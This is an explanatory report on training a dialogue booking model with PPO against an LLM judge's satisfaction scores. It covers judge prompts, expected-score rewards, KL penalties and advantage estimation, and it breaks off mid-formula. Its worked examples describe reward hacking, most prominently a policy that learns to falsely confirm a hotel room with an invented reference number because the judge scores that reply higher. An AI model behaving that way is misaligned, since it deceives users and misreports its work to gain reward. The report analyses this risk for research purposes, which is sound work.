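# Training a dialogue model with PPO on satisfaction scores predicted by a language model, and the risk of over-optimising against the judge

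## The parts of the system and the terms used

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Many are now built on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers can train a language model for conversation in two stages. It first learns to imitate replies that people wrote. It then generates its own replies, another language model predicts how satisfied a user would be with each, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from rewards by trial and error, makes the high-scoring replies more likely. *Unlocking the Potential of User Feedback* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes this method for conversations about bookings. The second stage is cheap because it needs no human ratings, but it trains the dialogue model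 on predictions of satisfaction, which contain errors.

### A hotel booking

Researchers usually sort dialogue systems by purpose. A task-oriented system helps with a specific job, such as reserving a table or finding a train. An open-domain system, or chatbot, talks about anything. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, note that researchers have evaluated task-oriented systems by whether they complete the task and open-domain systems by whether people find them engaging.

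*MultiWOZ* is a standard source of task-oriented conversations. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to type 10,438 conversations in which one person played a tourist in Cambridge and another played a clerk with a database to search. Each tourist worked from a written goal, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, booking it for three people and five nights from Monday, and getting a reference number.

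The dialogue model acts as a booking clerk. In this example, the user has asked for a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, and the system has found one. The user has accepted it, asked to book for three people for five nights from Monday, and requested the reference number. The conversation up to this point is the dialogue history, which is the model's input. The model's output is the next reply. A good reply confirms the stay and gives the reference number; this report calls it the "completed booking". A poor reply, called the "repeated question", asks which part of town the user would like, which the user said at the start.

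A judge then scores the reply. Here, a judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare replies. Hu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to read the history and the reply and return a satisfaction score, its prediction of how satisfied the user would be. These scores usually run from 1 to 5. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) told their human raters to give a 1 if the system fails to understand and fulfil the request, a 2 if it understands the request but does not satisfy it in any way, and a 3 if it partly satisfies the request or explains how the user could get it satisfied. A system gets a 4 if it satisfies the request with surplus information or extra turns, and a 5 if it does so completely and efficiently. On this scale, the completed booking looks like a 5 and the repeated question would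 get a 2 at best.

### What imitation can and cannot teach

The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It takes a model that has already learned from a great deal of general text and adjusts its parameters so that it gives high probability to the replies in a dataset. The human clerk's actual words are the reference reply, and for each history the training loss is

loss = −log p(reference reply | history).

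Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the history and the tokens before it. If every token of a twenty-token reply has probability 0.9, the reply has a probability of about 0.12 and a loss of about 2.1. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the method reinforces every token of the reference equally.

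This equal treatment of errors is a weakness. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) observes that the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice between synonyms. In the hotel example, a model that puts 90% on "Monday" and 10% on "Tuesday" has a loss of 0.105 on that word. A model that puts 90% on "booked" and 10% on "reserved" has the same loss, though only the wrong day would leave three people without a room.

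The loss also rewards a model for copying bad replies, such as the repeated questions that human clerks ask. Hu and colleagues show a conversation about trains in which the reference reply asks for the place of departure after the user has given it. A model that imitated the data perfectly would ask too.

The training data also has only one reference reply for each dialogue history. After the user's last message, a clerk might reasonably confirm the booking, check the dates first, or mention the price. Zhang, Ou and Yu (2019), in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses under the Same Context*, argued that models trained on such data learn the most common action and neglect rarer ones that are equally appropriate. They addressed this without reinforcement learning, by searching the training data for every action that clerks had taken in the same situation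 and training on a balanced sample of those actions. This made the replies more varied and more appropriate, so better data can fix some of the problems with imitation.

The judge scores only finished replies, so ordinary training cannot optimise the score directly, even with better data. Ordinary training calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, so the loss must vary smoothly with the parameters. The judge's score doesn't, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the reply the same but occasionally changes a word and makes the score jump, for example from 2 to 5. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes the ability to optimise whole-sequence objectives of this kind as a key advantage of reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples replies, looks up their scores, and makes the replies that scored well more probable, without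 needing any information about how the judge produced the scores.

### Policy, reward and drift

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Here the policy is the dialogue model, treated as a probability distribution over replies given the conversation so far. We write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces reply y after conversation history x. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Hu and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to raise it, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

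A judge's score can serve as the reward directly. The older and still common arrangement puts a reward model in between, a model trained on ratings or comparisons to output one number per reply. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs by taking a supervised model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number. People compared pairs of summaries, and for each pair the training loss was

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

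where r is the reward model's output and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, the model is in effect predicting with 73% confidence that a person would choose it.

The policy starts out as a copy of the supervised model. Developers keep a second copy frozen, and this is the reference model, π₀. The distance between the two is the usual gauge of how much reinforcement learning has changed the policy, and the usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence: the average, over replies that the policy writes, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Suppose the reference model gives the completed booking a probability of 0.6, the repeated question 0.3 and some other reply 0.1, and training moves the policy to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is then

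0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.12 nats,

the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure takes no account of whether the change was for the better.

Most recipes subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and a coefficient called β sets its weight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in this line, used the penalty to stop the policy from straying too far from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues kept it both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained.

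### Where the recipe came from

Dialogue researchers have long tried to predict user satisfaction. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, modelled it as a weighted sum of task success and what they called costs, such as the number of utterances, with weights from a regression on users' own ratings. They were partly reacting against scoring a system by how well it matched reference answers, which tied the system to one dialogue strategy.

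Researchers soon used such estimates as rewards. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) traces the practice to 1998 and gives a later example. Ultes trained a small neural network on 200 telephone calls to a bus information service, in which three experts had rated the quality of every turn from 1 to 5. The reward for a conversation was five points for each step of the network's final rating above 1, minus one point per turn. In simulated conversations about hotels, restaurants and laptops, policies trained on this reward completed about as many tasks as policies trained on task success, and had higher satisfaction. But the satisfaction figures came from the estimators, so the figures are weak evidence of what people would have thought.

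Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, tested a satisfaction estimator that read only the text. On the harder of two simulated bus-timetable tasks, using the estimator raised the success rate to 97%, compared with 81% for the conventional reward. In a preliminary test on restaurant bookings, a domain the estimator had not seen, the success rate was 44%, with wide variation, compared with 99% for the conventional reward. These results suggest that a satisfaction estimate that is a good training target in one domain may be a poor one in a related domain.

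These estimators all needed human labels. Sun and colleagues supplied a large set, hiring 40 annotators to rate 6,800 conversations, 1,000 of them from MultiWOZ.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed separately, around general language tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its basic form in three steps: training a model that can follow users' questions, training a reward model on human preferences, and optimising the first model against the reward model. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the collection of methods that turn a raw language model into a usable product.

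*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the comparisons for harmlessness, following a short list of written principles. The paper called this RL from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The method still used the AI's comparisons to train a reward model, which then provided the reward for training the policy. Hu and colleagues (2023) instead prompted a language model to give a rating on the dialogue researchers' earlier satisfaction scale, and used that rating directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues did the same for summaries and general helpful dialogue, with a scale of 1 to 10.

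### Score, rating and interest

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In this system, the measure can fail in more than one way, because the judge's score can differ from the rating a real user would give, and that rating can differ from what actually serves the user.

Suppose the hotel is full on Monday. In an honest reply, the system tells the user this and offers another hotel. In a false confirmation, it thanks the user warmly, confirms five nights for three people, and gives an invented reference number. A judge that sees only the conversation may well give the false confirmation a 5, and so may the user, who has nothing else to go on until the party arrives. The honest reply would probably get a 3 on the scale that Sun and colleagues used. To make their conversations more realistic, Budzianowski and colleagues deliberately included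 cases like this, giving some of their tourists goals that nothing in the database could meet.

The score and the rating can differ because the judge predicts badly. Another problem is that the human labels used to check a judge often come from onlookers, such as Sun and colleagues' annotators, who read other people's conversations. Ultes preferred expert raters because users' own ratings vary so much. That is sensible for training an estimator, but some of the variation may be real differences in what people want. About 89% of the rated turns from MultiWOZ got a 3, and only 6 out of 12,553 got a 5, so a judge could agree with most of these labels by always answering 3.

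A satisfaction rating also reflects more than whether the system completed the task. Siro and colleagues had five workers rate each of 40 conversations about film recommendations. Overall impression correlated equally with task completion and with whether the system tried to intrigue the user into accepting something unfamiliar (a rank correlation of 0.79 in both cases). The raters were too divided for a clear verdict on 8 of the conversations. Charm presumably counts for less with hotel rooms than with films, and the correlation doesn't show that intriguing the user caused the higher ratings. Still, a system trained to raise such ratings might learn to sell its suggestions harder.

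Experimenters call the score that training raises the proxy reward. The gold reward is whatever they treat as the truth, such as human ratings, correct answers or a stronger model's score. Over-optimisation is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward because of the evaluator's errors, without improving the replies. The choice of gold reward affects which failures an experiment can detect. If the gold reward is the ratings that people gave at the end of the chat, and those people believed the false confirmation, the experimenters will record it as a success.

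## How a judge's satisfaction score is turned into a reward

PPO needs a numerical reward for every reply the policy writes, but the judge is a language model and produces text. Developers therefore prompt the judge to rate each reply, and a program converts the rating into a reward. The prompt and the conversion both matter because training cannot favour one reply over another if both get the same reward.

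### The judge's prompt

The prompt that Hu and colleagues gave ChatGPT begins with a description of the task and the criteria for each satisfaction score. It then explains the data format and gives up to six example dialogues. The conversation to be scored follows, with the policy's candidate reply as the last utterance. The prompt ends by asking for an explanation and a score. In the hotel example, the judge would read everything up to the request for a reference number, followed by the repeated question. It might explain that the user had already named the area, and give a score of 2.

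A regular expression, a pattern for finding text, then extracts the score. This step can fail without anyone noticing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained scores, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The mistake would be even harder to spot with satisfaction scores, since about nine in ten of the MultiWOZ labels are 3s. Discarding a reply whose score is missing is safer than assuming a default.

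Lee and colleagues used a shorter prompt. For helpful dialogue, it describes the judge as an expert rater and defines a scale from 1 (useless and dishonest) to 10 (perfectly helpful and honest). The conversation and the reply follow. The prompt contains no instruction to give reasons. The version for summaries ends with "SCORE:", so the judge's next token should be the rating.

### One score or an average over scores

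Before the judge writes that token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. Lee and colleagues take the probabilities of the scores from 1 to 10, scale them so that they add up to one, and calculate the expected score

s = Σ i · P(i),

where P(i) is the probability of score i. They then rescale s to lie between −1 and 1, and this is the reward. On a scale of 1 to 5, the linear rescaling is (s − 3)/2.

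Suppose the policy writes two replies to the user who wants to book the hotel. The "chatty booking" confirms the stay, gives the reference number and adds a paragraph about breakfast. The "partial booking" confirms the stay but leaves out the reference number. The judge's probabilities might be as follows.

| | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most likely score | Expected score | Reward from expected score |
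|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatty booking | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.30 | 0.650 |
| Partial booking | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.55 | 0.275 |

A program that reads only the most likely score gives both replies a 4, which becomes a reward of 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes a reply more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. If the baseline is the average of the two rewards, then with expected scores the chatty booking's reward is 0.19 above it and the partial booking's is 0.19 below, so the policy learns to include the reference number. With the most likely scores, both rewards equal the baseline, so the policy learns nothing from the pair.

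GRPO, a relative of PPO, samples several replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives every reply in the group the same score, it adds nothing to their ranking. PPO usually learns its baseline from many conversations, so two equal scores can still make both replies more likely or both less likely, but they don't show which reply was better.

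*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the problem with a tie rate, the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards. If six of eight replies get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. The tie rate for satisfaction scores could easily be higher. If a judge gave 3s as often as the human annotators did, two turns picked at random would both get a 3 about 81% of the time. Two replies to the same message are more alike than two random turns, so they could tie even more often.

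Expected scores also agree better with people. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on two sets of human preferences between replies. The expected score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored replies from 1 to 9 without giving reasons, using the expected score raised its accuracy on one of the sets from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

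Ties explain a good part of this. The small model's most likely score was the same for both replies in 35% of pairs, and the average would have picked the right reply in 69% of those pairs. A finer scale was a poor substitute for averaging, because with 99 points the small model still tied on 24% of pairs and GPT-4o tied slightly more often than on the coarser scale.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found a similar advantage with a far larger judge, which reached 0.744 on a preference benchmark with expected scores and 0.698 with the most likely ones. These benchmarks test general helpfulness, reasoning and safety, but the advantage probably extends to scoring dialogue, since Wang, Zhang and Choi also cite earlier work in which expected scores did better on that task.

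Asking the judge for a decimal such as 3.8 spreads its confidence over several choices, because the number takes several tokens, according to *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026). The paper adds that rounding does the most harm when the score is a training target rather than only a reported figure.

Developers can compute the expected score only if they have access to the judge's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. The expected score also doesn't show how uncertain the judge is, since the reward is the same whether the judge puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

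Whether to ask the judge for reasons depends on which kind of score the developers use. A judge's scores tend to vary less after it has written an explanation. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, asking GPT-4o for reasons cut the average spread of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When the researchers used the average of a judge's scores for a reply, leaving out the reasons gave better accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

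Wahi found that moving the judge's explanation from after the score to before it raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%, with no change to the criteria. The judge wrote reasons in both versions, but in the first they came too late to affect the score. This result is compatible with the previous finding, although the two seem opposed. Reasons should come first if a program will parse a single number, and are probably best left out if it will use the expected score. Hu and colleagues' prompt fits the first case, and Lee and colleagues' fits the second.

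Examples in the prompt can also lower a judge's agreement with people. When Lee and colleagues had a judge compare summaries, adding eight examples to a detailed prompt reduced that agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

### Prompted judges, trained judges and staleness

A prompted judge is attractive mainly because it needs no labelled conversations. Where labels exist, a small trained model can be much more accurate. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to propose signs of satisfaction, such as the user giving thanks for a quick solution, and another model to write sample messages for each sign. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a user was satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied from how closely the user's real message resembled the samples. Once trained, the classifier needed only a model that turns text into numerical vectors, not a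 large language model.

The measure of success was F1, which combines precision (the share of turns given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of turns deserving the label that get it). On MultiWOZ, the trained classifier's F1 averaged 57.3% over the three classes, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4 prompted with three examples. The gap was wider on two other sets of conversations.

This classifier can't easily replace the judge in PPO because it takes the user's next message as input, and no user responds when the policy writes a new reply to a recorded conversation. Developers could have another model play the user, but then that model's mistakes would affect the reward. A trained estimator may also fail in a new domain, as Rojas-Barahona's did when it moved from bus timetables to restaurants.

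Developers can also combine the two approaches by distilling a prompted judge into a smaller reward model, as in the standard form of RLAIF. They then need to run the judge only before reinforcement learning begins, so they can use a large one. This is a benefit because, when Lee and colleagues tested judges on summaries, the largest judge's choices matched people's 78.0% of the time and the smallest judge's 62.7%.

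The drawback is that the reward model becomes stale during training. It usually learns from replies that the initial policy wrote, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes and its replies look less like those examples. Developers can periodically collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, which takes time, or they can have the judge score each new reply during training, as Hu and colleagues did and as Lee and colleagues did in direct RLAIF. The second option requires running the judge on every sampled reply, and Lee and colleagues used their smallest judge to save computing power.

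Lee and colleagues compared a summarisation policy trained on live scores from a judge with one trained on a distilled reward model, using judges of the same size. People preferred the policy trained on live scores in 60% of direct comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that avoiding staleness was part of the reason. The experiment can't confirm this because the scoring methods also differed. The live judge gave scores from 1 to 10, while the distilled reward model learned from pairwise preferences. Even with live scoring, the policy can still find replies that the judge overrates.

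### Scores or comparisons

Scoring each reply separately takes little compute and directly produces a number. But *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains models to reason about emotions in social scenes and art, warns that the scores language models give separately tend to drift and cluster, so answers of different quality get similar rewards. It instead shows the judge all the candidate answers together and tells it to compare them before scoring.

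A judge's comparisons can conflict with its scores and with each other. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had the same model score replies and compare them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B, the scores and comparisons conflicted for 23.3% of pairs, including those where only one method found a tie. Using expected scores on a finer scale reduced this to 14.9%. The comparisons also contradicted one another in 15.2% of the groups tested. For example, a judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, an order that no set of rewards can reproduce. Replacing ambiguous ties with the judge's underlying probabilities reduced these contradictions to 4.4% of groups.

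Showing two replies together also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. Lee and colleagues measured it by swapping the order and asking again. Their largest judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while their smallest did so for 56%, nearly always the second. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the answers, which doubles the number of judgments. Eight replies form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments, while scoring the replies separately takes eight.

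Whether the judge should compare replies or score them depends partly on the judge. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared replies (90.5%) than when it scored them (88.0%), while Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with scores (79.3%) than with comparisons (74.2%). Comparisons within a group also don't show how good the replies are in absolute terms, so if the policy writes eight versions of the repeated question, one of them still ranks first.

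### One reply or the whole conversation

A judge that rates one reply at a time can miss effects that appear later. For example, a question about the user's budget may seem unnecessary when it is asked but save several turns later. A rating of the whole conversation would include that benefit, but it is a single number for many replies and doesn't show which of them contributed to it.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide up the rating. The researchers used recorded video calls between pairs of people, averaging about half an hour, after which each person had reported how positive or negative they felt. They gave a language model the transcript and one person's rating, and told it to distribute the rating over the other person's utterances so that the parts added up to the total. For a hotel booking that the user rated 4, the model might assign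 +3 to finding a suitable hotel, −1 to the repeated question, +2 to the completed booking and 0 to everything else.

A small reward model then learned to predict these turn-level rewards from the text by minimising the squared error. The researchers used this reward model to train Llama 2 with PPO. In a second version, the language model that divided up the rating also received descriptions of the listener's facial expressions, gaze and voice. The reward model received only text in both versions.

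Crowd workers read conversation histories with replies from several models and chose the best reply on each of nine criteria. The table gives percentages for two of these criteria, whether the workers would want to talk to the model again and whether the reply was sensible.

| Conversations | Criterion | Llama 2 before PPO | Ratings split from text alone | Ratings split using listener's reactions |
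|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | Would talk to it again | 16.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Synthetic social chats | Would talk to it again | 5.3 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Emotional support | Would talk to it again | 17.1 | 31.1 | 39.9 |
| Emotional support | Sensible | 92.0 | 83.0 | 77.0 |

On the video calls, where the rewards came from, both versions improved on the original model. An older method that used a hand-designed rule for facial expressions still scored slightly higher, at 23.3%, on whether people wanted to talk again. On synthetic chats, the text-only version was no better than the original model. In the emotional-support results, people were much more willing to return to the trained models but found fewer of their replies sensible. Each model comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

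The text-only split is also doubtful because its turn-level rewards were no higher on turns where the listener's face showed a positive reaction. The rewards did add up to the final ratings far more accurately than those of earlier methods, but this is easy for a language model that has been told the final rating. Deciding which turns deserve the credit is harder, and the researchers found that small changes to the prompt's wording could considerably change how the model divided it.

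### Why satisfaction is hard to predict

The listener's reactions helped because they contain information that the reply does not. Most satisfaction estimators for recorded conversations use the user's next message, and one like "No, I said the centre" is strong evidence that the user is unhappy. A judge in PPO must score the reply before the user sends that message. Hu and colleagues note that their judge used only the system's response. Longer conversations make the problem worse. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) argues that satisfaction over a long conversation remains hard to predict without information about the user's emotions.

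Bad ratings are also rare in some of the data. In the labels that Hu and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of turns got a 1. The share of bad ratings depends partly on how researchers combine the raters' scores. Kim and colleagues averaged each turn's ratings and counted anything below 3 as dissatisfied, so two 3s and a 2 were enough. By that rule, 27.4% of their MultiWOZ turns were dissatisfied. In *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026), users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them in 107 ChatGPT conversations, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages came directly after such a reply.

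Users also differ in what satisfies them. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studies 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which people seeking help regularly rated their supporters from 1 to 5. It puts users who gave a 4 or 5 more than 60% of the time in a majority group and everyone else in a minority group, which accounted for 18.6% of conversations. Both groups preferred emotional responses, such as reassurance, to practical ones, such as suggestions. The difference was larger in the minority group, which gave high ratings to 44% of emotional responses and 33% of practical ones, compared with 94% and 91% in the majority group.

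Fu and colleagues used PPO to train the satisfaction estimator rather than a dialogue model. The estimator received a reward of +1 for predicting a user's rating correctly and −1 otherwise. The KL penalty normally keeps the estimator close to a single reference model, which mostly reflects the majority. Fu and colleagues instead trained a separate reference model for each group and matched each conversation to whichever model assigned its text a higher probability.

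The benefit varied between versions of the estimator. F1 on low ratings rose from 0.22 under ordinary PPO to 0.36 with one version and from 0.25 to 0.29 with a plainer one, but fell from 0.34 to 0.33 with a third, which had learned to write out detailed reasoning. A prompted GPT-4.1 mini with no special training scored 0.40 on low ratings but did much worse on high ones.

Even the best of these estimators would miss or mislabel many unhappy users. The minority, as defined, may also include both users with unusual preferences and users who just had a bad supporter, and a better estimator of their ratings would need to handle both.

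### Checking a judge against people

Developers normally test a judge by comparing its scores with human ratings, and adjust the prompt until the two agree. A small test set makes the agreement misleading. Wahi's code-quality judge reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% with the same prompt on the full set of 54.

Agreement on 15 items is only a rough estimate, since 12 correct out of 15 is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 93%. The true rate is likely to be near the low end if developers chose the prompt because it did well on those items. Senior engineers also scored the first 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the drop in agreement may be disagreement between two models.

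For satisfaction scores, a test set this small would be even less useful. If nine in ten labels are 3s, 15 random turns will contain only one or two with any other rating, so developers would learn almost nothing about whether the judge recognises a bad reply. They need to deliberately include enough turns with rare ratings and keep a separate set of conversations that they never use for tuning.

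High average agreement can also hide errors that are all in the same direction. Wahi's judge was lenient towards code that looked professional. One program steadily used up memory until it crashed, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style. The human expert gave it a 1. A dialogue judge with this bias would overrate a reply that politely confirms a room in a full hotel.

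A bias towards length is harder to detect because people share it. In the summarisation experiments by Lee and colleagues, people preferred the policy trained with AI feedback to the supervised model 71% of the time, but the policy's summaries were about a quarter longer. The researchers modelled how relative length affected people's choices and estimated that the preference would fall to 59% for summaries of equal length. In helpful dialogue, the correction lowered it only from 63% to 61%. A judge that favours long replies will agree with people more often than it should, so testing it against their choices won't expose the bias.

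The criteria in the prompt can have the opposite effect. On the scale Sun and colleagues used, surplus information turns a 5 into a 4, so the chatty booking should lose a point for its paragraph about breakfast. But a judge may not follow its criteria closely. Wahi revised the code judge's criteria and instructions over four rounds, partly to make it less lenient, and agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%.

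## How PPO trains the dialogue model on that reward

After the judge scores a batch of replies, PPO changes the dialogue model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Hu and colleagues chose it for dialogue because they thought that maximising the satisfaction score directly would be complex and unstable.

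### The training loop

PPO repeats these steps until the developers stop it:

1. Draw a batch of dialogue histories from the training data.
2. Have the policy write a reply to each history, and record the probability it gave to every token.
3. Have the judge score each finished reply.
4. Have the reference model compute its own probability for every token of the same replies, and subtract a KL penalty based on the difference.
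5. Have a value model predict the reward at each point in each reply, and use its predictions to estimate how much each token helped or hurt. This estimate is the token's advantage.
6. Update the policy a few times on this batch, making tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Clipping limits how far these updates go. Update the value model too, so that its predictions move closer to the rewards that the replies received.
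7. Discard the batch and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives typical settings from a reproduction of the summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues. The policy wrote 1,000,000 summaries in batches of 512, with four rounds of updates on each batch. It had only 116,722 posts to work from, so it summarised each one about 8.6 times.

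In Hu and colleagues' version, the exchange ends once the judge has scored the reply, so the policy's only penalty for asking a needless question is whatever the judge deducts from the score.

### Which models change and which stay frozen

| Model | Role | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the replies | Changes |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Changes |
| Reference model | Provides the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen |
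| Judge or reward model | Scores finished replies | Frozen |

If all four models are the same size, they need nearly four times as much memory as the policy alone, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Developers can reduce this. A judge that runs as a commercial service, like the ChatGPT judge that Hu and colleagues used, takes up none of the developers' memory. For their largest policy, Huang and colleagues moved the two frozen models out of the graphics processors' memory. Many systems also replace the value model with a value head, a small add-on to the policy that outputs one number per token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

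Huang and colleagues initialised the value model from their reward model, which already produces scores. A prompted judge writes its score as text, so it doesn't provide the same ready-made starting point. Lee and colleagues initialised their value model from the supervised model instead.

### The reward after the KL penalty

The reward for reply y to history x is

r(x, y) = score(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

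where π is the policy and π₀ is the reference model. The logarithm is positive if the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write this reply, and negative if it has become less likely.

Suppose that when the hotel is full on Monday, the judge gives the honest reply a 3 and the false confirmation a 4. The reference model writes the honest reply 95% of the time and the false confirmation 5% of the time, but early training has shifted these to 80% and 20%. With β = 0.2, the false confirmation's reward is 4 − 0.2 × log(0.20/0.05) = 3.72. The honest reply gets a small bonus because it has become less likely, so its reward is 3 − 0.2 × log(0.80/0.95) = 3.03. The false confirmation still has the higher reward, so training will keep making it more likely.

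Like the log-probability of a reply, the penalty is a sum over tokens. Each token gets the reward

r_t = −β log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_t is the token and y_<t is the part of the reply before it. The last token also gets the judge's score. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the final token of a summary carries a score of 4.50 and the rewards for the other tokens are only KL penalties. Splitting the penalty charges the policy at the particular words where it departs from the reference model.

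Some developers put the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains a dialogue agent for caregiving, does this in its PPO version, with β = 0.02.

### Estimating which tokens helped

The judge gives one score for the whole reply, but PPO updates the probabilities of individual tokens. The value model helps assign credit to individual tokens by using the dialogue history and the reply so far to predict the total reward still to come. If the prediction drops after a token, that token was probably a mistake.

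The change at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V_{t+1} − V_t,

where V_t is the prediction just before the token and V_{t+1} is the prediction just after it. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so V is zero. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) set out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the changes from that token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

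A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

The full formula also has a discount factor, γ, which makes distant rewards count for less. Lambert notes that nearly all language-model systems set γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole reply. A common value for λ is 0.95.

Suppose the hotel has a room, the user wants it from Monday, and the policy writes "Booked from Tuesday". The judge gives this reply a score of 2. The table counts each word as one token and leaves out the KL penalty.

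| Token | Prediction before it | Change (δ) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked | 3.5 | 0.3 | −1.32 | −1.5 |
| from | 3.8 | 0.0 | −1.70 | −1.8 |
| Tuesday | 3.8 | −1.6 | −1.79 | −1.8 |
| (end of reply) | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

With λ = 0, the advantage is the δ column, so nearly all the blame correctly falls on "Tuesday". With λ = 1, the advantage is the final score minus the prediction before the token, so "from" gets as much blame as "Tuesday". This error averages out over many replies, since "from" also appears in replies that continue with "Monday" and score well, but the policy needs more samples to learn from such noisy estimates.

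Low values of λ are risky because the value model can be wrong. Suppose its prediction had not fallen at "Tuesday", the wrong day, and had stayed at 3.8 until the judge's score arrived. With λ = 0, "Tuesday" would then get an advantage of zero, and only the end of the reply would get a negative one. With λ = 0.95, "Tuesday" would still get −1.71. The 2015 paper explains that an inaccurate value model biases the estimates whenever λ is below 1, and that λ = 1 avoids this bias but makes the estimates noisier.

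### Clipped updates

The simplest way to use the advantages is to take one step that raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, and then collect new replies. This is wasteful because each reply requires a judge call. But repeated steps on the same batch can change the policy so much that the advantages, which were calculated from the old policy's replies, no longer apply.

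PPO allows several steps by tracking how far each token's probability has moved since the policy wrote the batch:

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t).

It then maximises the average over all tokens of

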